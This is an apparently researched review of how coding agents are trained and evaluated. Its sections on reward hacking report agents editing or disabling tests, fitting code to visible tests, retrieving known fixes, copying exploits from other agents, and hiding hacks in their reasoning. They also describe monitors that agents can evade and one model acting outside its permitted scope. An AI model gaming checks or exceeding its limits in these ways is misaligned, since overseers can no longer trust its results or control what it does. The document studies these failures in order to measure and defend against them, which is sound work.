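| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate when it occurred | Difference from overall rate |
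|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Choosing changes by reasoning about the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Altering test settings or the environment | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
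| Altering tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |

The labels also cover innocent behaviour, so these figures aren't rates of cheating. In one example of altering tests, an agent working on a Django bug wrote a new test file to reproduce it, as a careful programmer would. The reviewer flagged the file because it could have affected the grading if the agent had left it in place.

The pass rates also don't show how much each behaviour helped. The Qwen team suggests that cleaning the environments removed much of the advantage of tampering. But an agent may also tamper when it is stuck on a hard task, which would lower the pass rate for that behaviour whether or not tampering works. All the correlations with passing are weak, and the strongest is −0.113 on a scale from −1 to 1.

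Retrieving the solution is the main exception. It was rare, but about 3% of all rollouts passed this way (its frequency multiplied by its pass rate), which is roughly one in 19 passes. In ordinary training, each of these rollouts would earn the full reward.

### Training with and without a monitor

The team then trained Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that checked each rollout's commands, network requests, files opened and edited, and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. When the monitor found one, training reduced the reward for that behaviour. At regular intervals during training, a reviewing agent read recent rollouts, mainly ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and the team added to the list any new shortcut that kept appearing.

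For comparison, the team trained the model without the monitor. In that run, the pass rate could stay high or rise while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. Late in training, the share of rollouts that passed without a shortcut fell sharply, which did not happen in the monitored run.

The table shows the final results. A pass is clean if the monitor didn't flag it, and the column for all passes adds the clean and flagged ones.

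| Benchmark | All passes, without → with monitor | Clean passes | Flagged passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.84% → 65.68% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.49% → 67.17% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.04% → 50.40% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% |
| Average | 68.79% → 61.09% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% |

The total pass rate was lower with the monitor on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at that number would have chosen the model that took shortcuts in more than a third of its attempts.

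Clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53% because far fewer attempts were flagged, not because unflagged attempts passed more often. The share of rollouts with no flag rose from 62.24% without the monitor to 98.69% with it, while the pass rate among them fell from about 65% to about 61%. This lower pass rate doesn't mean that the monitored model was a worse programmer, since the other model may have taken shortcuts mainly on harder tasks. The clean-pass rate may also understate the unmonitored model's ability, because a flagged pass counts as a failure even if the agent could have solved the task unaided, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could for many of the fixes it looked up on SWE-bench Pro. A fairer comparison would run both models in containers where the shortcuts aren't available.

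The same monitor is used to train the model and to measure the result. Training penalises the patterns on the list, and a pass counts as clean if it contains none of them. The monitor would therefore count a pass as clean if the model used a shortcut that the reviewing agent didn't recognise, or if it remembered the solution. The fall in flagged passes to 0.56% is good evidence that the model stopped doing what the monitor looks for. To find out whether it switched to other shortcuts, the passes would have to be checked by people or by a monitor that played no part in the training.

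### How a few bad examples spread

In most repositories, it is hard to check whether a patch that passes the tests is correct. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a small arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 7 + 5). One file contains the puzzle and another contains the test, and the model can rewrite both. Its reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle, so they know exactly which passes are hacks.

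Of eight small models trained on a puzzle by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to exploit a loophole. The other six got better at solving the puzzle, even though the same loophole was open to them.

The researchers then added supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. This common way of filtering solutions can't remove hacks, because they also pass the test.

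After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Several started hacking within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking more than 96% of the time. Some models stopped producing correct solutions that they had produced before. Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20%, so a few bad examples don't affect every model in the same way.

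A further experiment varied the share of hacks while keeping the fine-tuning data at 2,000 examples. Qwen2.5-3B went on to hack about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples were hacks, and roughly 45% to 52% of the time when 10% or 20% were. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models that had stayed below 20%, reached about 80% at all three levels, though it took longer when fewer of the examples were hacks.

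The examples may also teach a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been shown o4-mini's hacks, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, left the test intact and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

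These were small models on a toy problem, and they could freely edit the test file, whereas graders for repository tasks usually supply their own tests. But many coding agents also start with fine-tuning on another model's successful attempts, and Khalifa and colleagues' results are a good reason to check those attempts for hacks before reinforcement learning makes the hacks more common.

### Why warnings do little

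A simpler remedy would be to tell the agent not to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tried this with seven finished agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. The agents had to write programs that make predictions from tables of data, and each table contained a planted shortcut. In one task, the training data and the public test include readings from the same sources, such as devices. An agent can learn the general pattern in the data or look up each source's earlier readings. The lookup gives a better public score but is useless on the hidden test, which contains only new sources.

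Two language models judged each run for reward hacking, and 57.1% of their verdicts were positive. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it often recorded no experiments. Among the runs where it recorded some, the rate was 46.8%.

In half the runs, the instructions warned against this kind of shortcut. The warning lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. The researchers also had agents assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, but this made no difference.

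It is debatable whether the runs without a warning count as cheating. The agents were told to improve the public score, and their instructions didn't mention validity. The instructions did forbid using the public test's answers except through the scoring program, but looking up a device's earlier readings in the training data doesn't break that rule. This defence doesn't apply to the runs with a warning. In at least 88% of their hacked runs, six of the seven agents showed that they had recognised the problem, so ignorance doesn't explain much of the hacking. However, Prasad and colleagues tested finished agents, so their results can't show whether reinforcement learning produced this behaviour.

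Warnings during training seem no more reliable. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on programming-contest problems with a deliberately weak grader. When the instructions described the grader's weaknesses and prohibited exploiting them, the models started hacking later and did it less, but they still learned to do it.

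### Hacks that pass from one agent to another

Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when such a model works alongside others. They first trained models on invented documents about the grader's weaknesses, then used reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that hack. They graded every program twice, once with the weak grader and once with a strict one that runs only the solution and compares its outputs with the right answers. A program counted as a hack if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak grader and failed the strict one.

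Other agents then received some of the hacking agent's passing programs as examples and had to solve different problems. These agents had no training in hacking, and nobody told them to copy the exploit. The table gives the results with ten examples from an agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, whose exploits mostly interfered with how the testing software reports failures.

| Agent that received the examples | Hacks on the first attempt | Hacks after feedback, where the first attempt failed |
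|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

The two columns cover different sets of problems, so they can't be added together. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the hack on its first attempt, but on problems where that attempt failed, it hacked about a quarter of the time. A test with only one attempt per problem would have missed this. Most of the smaller open models rarely copied the hack in either setting, perhaps because they couldn't make it work.

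The kind of exploit also matters. Examples from a second agent, based on Gemma-3-12B, led to far fewer copies. Its programs usually ended the tests early. Hu and colleagues suggest that this looks out of place in a solution, whereas the Qwen agent's files look like ordinary test setup.

Hacks can also spread along a chain, in which each agent learns from the passing programs of the one before. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs are hacks and each agent sees k of them. The chance that an agent sees a hack is about kx. Let θ be the chance that it hacks after seeing one, and u the chance that it passes when it has seen none. The share of hacks among the next set of passing programs is then about kθx/u, so the hacks spread if

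R = kθ / u

is greater than 1, and die out if it is less than 1. With five examples, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, R is 1.25, and a 4% share of hacks grows to about 5%. If the agents pass 80% of the time without hacking, R is about 0.63, and the share falls to about 2.5%. Honest programs crowd out hacks on easy problems, but on hard ones there are fewer of them. In the experiments, hacks did persist in several chains on hard problems after the original agent had left. In some chains they became more common, and the comments in the code made a more persuasive case for them.

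The hacks spread entirely through code and text that the agents read, without further training. The experiment made copying easy by presenting the hacks as successful examples. But companies also train models on agents' passing attempts, and the *Countdown-Code* results suggest that some models can learn to hack from very few examples.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might also start to behave badly elsewhere, as Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Their models learned to hack coding tasks used in the company's own training and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).

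The Anthropic team proposed three remedies: preventing the hacking, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The reasoning is that a model that hacks with permission isn't disobeying anyone, so training is less likely to make it disobedient in general.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built an open version with four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. In some runs, the model's instructions described the possible hacks and prohibited using them. In others, the model learned about the hacks from roughly 70,000 invented documents. All four models learned to hack when the instructions described the hacks, but only the two Olmo models did when the information came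 from the documents.

The spread to other misconduct was much less consistent. For the Olmo models that had learned from documents, the rate of bad behaviour averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% over six tests. In the worst run, the model failed one test, on framing a colleague, 65% of the time, which accounted for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. Some of the misconduct also had causes other than hacking. One of the Olmo models became slightly more prone to misconduct even when it trained on tasks that it couldn't hack. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, reading the documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning, an effect the Anthropic team had not seen in its own model.

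These results support a narrower claim than the original, that learning to hack can come with worse behaviour elsewhere, but how much worse depends on the model and on how it learned about the hacks. The replication doesn't refute the original finding, because the open models were probably weaker than Anthropic's and trained on less varied tasks.

The replication provides little evidence about inoculation prompting. Models that had permission to hack misbehaved the most on average, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. But the rates were low and the margins of error wide, and Golechha and colleagues agreed in a reply to a reader that it was hard to conclude much from these rates.

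Both studies also found that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to whether it is hacking. In Golechha and colleagues' runs, Olmo 32B sometimes worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted a hack. In Hu and colleagues' document-trained models, the reasoning hid or excused about 30% of hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly all hacks by Llama and Gemma.

### Comparing the defences

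According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection combined several defences when it trained Beam, including grading each patch in a separate environment so that changes the agent made to its own container couldn't affect the grading. For command-line tasks, Reflection at first ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, but separated them after finding that the shared environment left too many opportunities for hacking.

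A separate environment doesn't stop an agent from copying a fix or fitting its code to visible tests. It also doesn't stop exploits inside the submitted files, because the grader has to run those files. Hu and colleagues' agents cheated this way. Their strict grader blocked the known exploits by running the solution on its own and comparing the outputs outside the testing software. This is easy for a contest problem with one function and known answers, but much harder for a large project whose tests depend on the testing software.

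Reflection also screened its command-line tasks before training. It gave an adversarial agent a list of known kinds of reward hacking, had it try to get full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution, and removed every task where it succeeded. Removing these tasks prevents the hacks, so they don't have to be detected during training. But the screening misses any exploit that the adversarial agent doesn't find, and a model that improves during training may find some of these. Reflection therefore kept removing tasks when new hacks appeared in its training runs. Each removed task might have been useful with a better grader.

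Finally, a language model checked every software submission that passed the tests. If it found a hack, the reward became zero. In the eight-rollout example, this restores the honest passes to +1.73 and gives the shortcut −0.58, the same as any other failure.

If a judge misses some hacks, hacking can still be rewarded more often than honest work. Suppose a shortcut always passes the tests and the judge catches it 90% of the time. The shortcut is then rewarded in 10% of attempts. If the model solves the task honestly only 5% of the time, hacking is rewarded twice as often. The judge therefore has to be most accurate on the hardest tasks. Giving a hack zero reward also has no effect when all the other attempts fail, because every advantage is then zero. A penalty aimed at the hack itself, like the one in Qwen's training, could still discourage it.

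Wrong accusations also harm training. If the judge rejects one of the two honest passes in the example, that rollout's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, and training discourages a correct solution. Hu and colleagues tested language models as judges of code from several agents. The judges blocked most of the hacks, but even the best judge rejected some genuine solutions. Most also let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so it may be better to hide the test result from them. During training, a model may also learn to write code that fools the judge.

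Reflection doesn't report how many hacks each defence caught or missed, but it reports how the finished model, Beam, behaved in scenarios run by an outside company, Gray Swan. In these, an agent could complete a task honestly or by breaking a stated rule. In 6 of 44 attempts, Beam adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests. In an exercise in breaking into a computer system, it stayed within the permitted scope in all five attempts when a solution existed there, but went outside it in four of five when the only solution lay outside. Most scenarios had only five attempts. There are also no results from before reinforcement learning, so the scenarios can't show whether training made Beam better or worse.

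## How scaffold, machine, chance and scoring rules change a result

Most of Gray Swan's scenarios had five attempts, so one different outcome would have moved Beam's rate in one of those scenarios by 20 percentage points. Coding benchmarks have far more tasks, so chance affects their scores less, but it still matters. Their scores also depend on the scaffold, the machine that runs the containers and the rules for counting successes. A score therefore reflects the whole setup, even when a leaderboard lists only the model's name.

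### One model in several scaffolds

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lolbench*, tested six models in up to five scaffolds on 100 large changes to big software systems, with one attempt per task. Claude Opus 5 got these results:

| Scaffold | Tasks resolved | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14% | 58 | $15.30 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14% | 186 | $43.60 |
| Pi | 13% | 186 | $39.70 |
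| OpenCode | 10% | 78 | $18.60 |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie, but mini-SWE-agent costs almost three times as much. OpenCode is only four tasks behind them in a single run, which is weak evidence that it is worse. Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the scaffold. Peng and colleagues compared the two effects using the four models that ran in every scaffold. For the share of requested features completed, the standard deviation was 62% of the mean across models and 24% across scaffolds.

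Those figures still mix the effect of the scaffold with luck. To separate the two, Liu and Han (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds, also called harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks each of four models passed in each run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
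|---|---|---|---|
| HY4-Preview | 26, then 24 | 21, then 24 | 23, then 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, then 20 | 27 both times | 24, then 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, then 18 | 18 both times | 22, then 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 (one run) | 38 (one run) | 36, then 37, then 36 |

In HY4-Preview's first runs, mini-SWE-agent scored 11 points higher than OpenCode. In the second runs, all three scaffolds scored the same. Across the models, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of these tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of mostly easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

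Some differences seem real, but their direction depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and the second runs gave similar results. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. Liu and Han connect this to OpenCode not continuing responses that hit the output length limit.

Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on their 642 repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks. Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than 2 points across mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, but a third open model, Inkling, scored 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were already near 96%, which left little room for a scaffold to raise their scores. Token use varied more, at least for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

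A scaffold can also change how an agent fails. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents a series of requests on the same repository. GLM-5.3-Flash broke protected tests in 26% of these series with mini-SWE-agent and in 36% to 62% with three other scaffolds. But Prasad and colleagues found no clear effect on reward hacking when they moved two of their agents to OpenCode. GPT-5.4's rate rose by 4.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 4.2, both within the margin of error.

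Earlier comparisons reported much larger gaps, including one of 27.4 points across five scaffolds running the same model. But Liu and Han point out that one of those five scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Some of the gap may therefore come from how well the researchers connected each scaffold to the benchmark.

Scaffold design matters most when the model has little context and time. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context, the text it can take in at once, and eight minutes per task. One scaffold kept the whole conversation in order, while the other shortened old command output as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first scaffold and 72 with the second. Production scaffolds usually have much looser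 limits, so this result doesn't contradict the small differences above.

Training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on attempts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the models without that fine-tuning varied far less. A low score in an unfamiliar scaffold may therefore be poor evidence of how well such a model works in the scaffold it was trained on.

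### Memory, time limits and flaky tests

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six settings that differed only in computing resources. The settings ranged from killing a container the moment it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources to imposing no limit.

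Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance could explain. Most attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, making it 6 points higher than under the strictest setting.

By then, the extra resources were helping agents solve tasks. On one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a large collection of data science packages. Under a tight limit, this used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A tight limit favours the second approach, so it can change which model looks better as well as how high both score.

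The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with 10 attempts at each. The post gives no margin of error. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two amounts of memory for each task: the amount guaranteed to the container and a higher limit at which the system kills it. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

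Time limits can also change a result. Dan and colleagues gave each attempt 50 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at the end. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 of 642 tasks but still passed 65 of them, so the limit caused at most 13 failures, or 2 percentage points. In LoLBench, an attempt ended after six hours, or after one hour without visible progress. With GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode, 49 attempts ended without a usable record of the agent's work, mostly because of timeouts. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that two other models sat idle in OpenCode until time ran out, so the scaffold may be partly responsible. A slow connection to the model also uses up time. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect.

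A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next, even with the same patch on the same machine. It might depend on the order in which tests run, or on another program responding quickly enough. Small failure rates add up because a patch must pass every test. A typical SWE-bench task has 52 tests. If each failed at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch would be marked wrong about 5% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵²). Some task builders run the reference patch three times beforehand, but this would expose the problem only about 14% of the time.

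Some apparent test failures come from the grading software. On SWE-bench Pro, the program that runs Python tests sometimes started up to 128 parallel workers for a small test file and crashed without running anything. Dan and colleagues capped the number of workers at four. They also found that Pi and OpenCode gave agents a different copy of Node, which runs JavaScript, than the grader used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed, so the attempt counted as a failure.

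### When a difference means anything

Suppose an agent passes a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the work one cares about. The standard error measures how far p typically lies from the agent's true success rate by chance:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86/100), or 3.5 percentage points, for an agent that solves 14 of 100 tasks, and √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, for one that solves 400 of 500.

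A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a rough one, but this works poorly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is more reliable. With z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
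|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 14 of 100 | 14% | 8.5% to 22.1% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76.3% to 83.3% |

The first two rows show Opus 5's LoLBench scores in OpenCode and Claude Code. When two scores come from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here it is 4.6 points, which is larger than the 4-point gap between the scores, so the result is no evidence that either scaffold is better. Two agents that score around 80% on separate samples of 500 tasks would need to be about 5 points apart for the gap to be good evidence that one is better.

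Most comparisons run both agents on the same tasks, which allows a more sensitive test based only on the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. If the first agent passes b tasks that the second fails, and the second passes c tasks that the first fails, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance when b − c is larger than about 2√(b + c).

Suppose agent A passes 415 of 500 tasks and agent B passes 400. If A alone passes 25 and B alone passes 10, the difference of 15 is larger than 2√35, or about 12, so A is probably better. If A alone passes 55 and B alone passes 40, the difference is still 15 but is smaller than 2√95, or about 19, so the difference could easily be luck. The total scores are the same in both cases, so you need the results for individual tasks to tell which case applies.

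These calculations assume one run per agent, and a second run may give a different score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using three models in two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which is meant to make the model always choose its most likely next token. A developer who ran an agent several times and published the best score could gain a few points without improving the agent.

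Scores on smaller benchmarks can vary more. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) ran each agent three times on 75 cases, asking it to judge whether a known vulnerability affected a particular project. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 points for MiniMax-M2.7. Liu and Han calculate that their 45 tasks would reveal a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

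### One success or every success

With several attempts per task, the score depends on how one combines them. Pass@k needs only one success in k attempts, while a stricter measure, sometimes written pass^k, requires all k to succeed. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, then for three attempts:

- at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%
- all three succeed with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%

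An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest would score 70% on both measures. Both agents have a pass@1 of 70%, so pass@1 doesn't distinguish an unreliable agent from one that always fails the same tasks.

The two measures can differ widely. Li and colleagues' GRPO-trained model, run eight times on SWE-bench Verified, would score 53.8% on the first and 18.7% on the second. The higher figure is useful if someone can recognise the correct patch among the eight, for example with a good test suite. Reliability matters more to someone who runs the agent once and can't easily check the result.

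### Partial credit, retries and cheating

LoLBench reports several measures of the same attempts, and they rank models differently. In the Codex scaffold, GLM-5.2 passed 32.0% of all fail-to-pass tests and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.6%. But a feature counts as complete only if all its tests pass, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 13.6% of the requested features, against 4.8% for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol fully resolved 3% of tasks and GLM-5.2 resolved 1%, which is too few to separate the two models.

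Retry rules also affect scores. In their scaffold comparison, Dan and colleagues repeated an attempt once if it ran out of time or the infrastructure killed it, unless it had already passed. They applied the same rule to every scaffold, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the scores may be slightly higher than with a strict single attempt. Liu and Han instead exclude attempts lost to infrastructure faults from the total and score timeouts like any other attempt.

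The treatment of cheating can change a result far more, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found with its time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on them and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

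P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and β = 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures human working time, not how long the model can keep running.

The curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

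Estimates of long horizons are also very uncertain, because fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the set had few tasks left that could show where its success rate would drop.

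In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
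| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives it credit for the exploit. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different scaffold might have given different horizons under all three rules.

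METR later changed the task set in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks should help to estimate strong models' time horizons, but those from the old and new task sets may not be directly comparable.

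### What to report with a score

Vats and Golev recommend publishing the full scaffold specification, token use and running time with any comparison of models. Liu and Han want to see a rerun next to any claimed difference between scaffolds. Together with the problems above, this suggests the following minimum:

| Part of the setup | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning effort |
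| Scaffold | Version, prompts, tools, and limits on context, output and turns |
| Tasks | Benchmark version and any tasks left out |
| Machine | Guaranteed and maximum memory and processors, time limit, network access |
| Attempts | Number per task, how they were combined, and the confidence interval |
| Scoring | Treatment of partial solutions, timeouts, crashes, retries and cheating |

Results for each task should be public too, so that others can count the tasks on which two agents disagree.

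How closely two setups have to match depends on what the test is for. Someone choosing between Claude Code and Codex can test each product with its own model and scaffold, because that is how they will use it. Comparing the models themselves requires running both in the same scaffold, and preferably repeating the comparison in at least one other. A test of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent alone would have missed the 14 points the model gained in OpenCode.

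## Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

A resolved rate measures only how often patches pass tests. Before merging a patch, maintainers also decide whether they want the code in their project, because they will have to read it, fix it and build on it.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from jsonschema, a C++ project. The task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to standard error, and to use it for every warning in the code. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there. Under the task's grading criteria, this is a reason to reject the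 patch.

### What reviewers look for

Much of a review concerns how well new code fits the existing code. Suppose the library with the invented `parse_duration` function already keeps a table of time units in another file. An agent that writes a second table inside the function can pass every test, but the next person who adds days as a unit will have to find and change both tables. Maintainers also want readable code, names and formatting that match the rest of the project, documentation, tests for the new behaviour, and no changes to unrelated files. They may know that a distant part of the program relies on the old behaviour, a dependency that SWE-bench's limited selection of tests can miss.

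Reviewers of agents' work raise many of these points. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) sorted 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests into 12 themes. Besides functional errors, reviewers often commented on documentation, restructuring, style, testing and security.

### METR's blind review

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

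The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who had written each one. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones.

METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, without a review. To check this, the maintainers looked at 31 such patches for 27 tasks and found acceptable patches for only one task. That sample was small and not random, and the audits described earlier found many correct patches that Verified's tests reject. METR may therefore somewhat underestimate how many patches maintainers would accept.

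Reviewers can also be too strict, or disagree with each other. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure:

normalised acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 70 of 100 tasks, and maintainers accept 34 of those patches. The raw gap is 70 − 34 = 36 points. Maintainers accept 68% of the human patches, so the model's normalised acceptance rate is 34% / 0.68 = 50%. Its test score stays at 70% because all the human patches pass the tests. The normalised gap is therefore 20 points.

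Across the five models, the share of patches that passed the tests exceeded the share that maintainers accepted by an average of 34.9 percentage points, or 24.2 after normalisation. These figures imply that about 58% of the patches passed and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches even after normalisation, though the averages imply about 42%.

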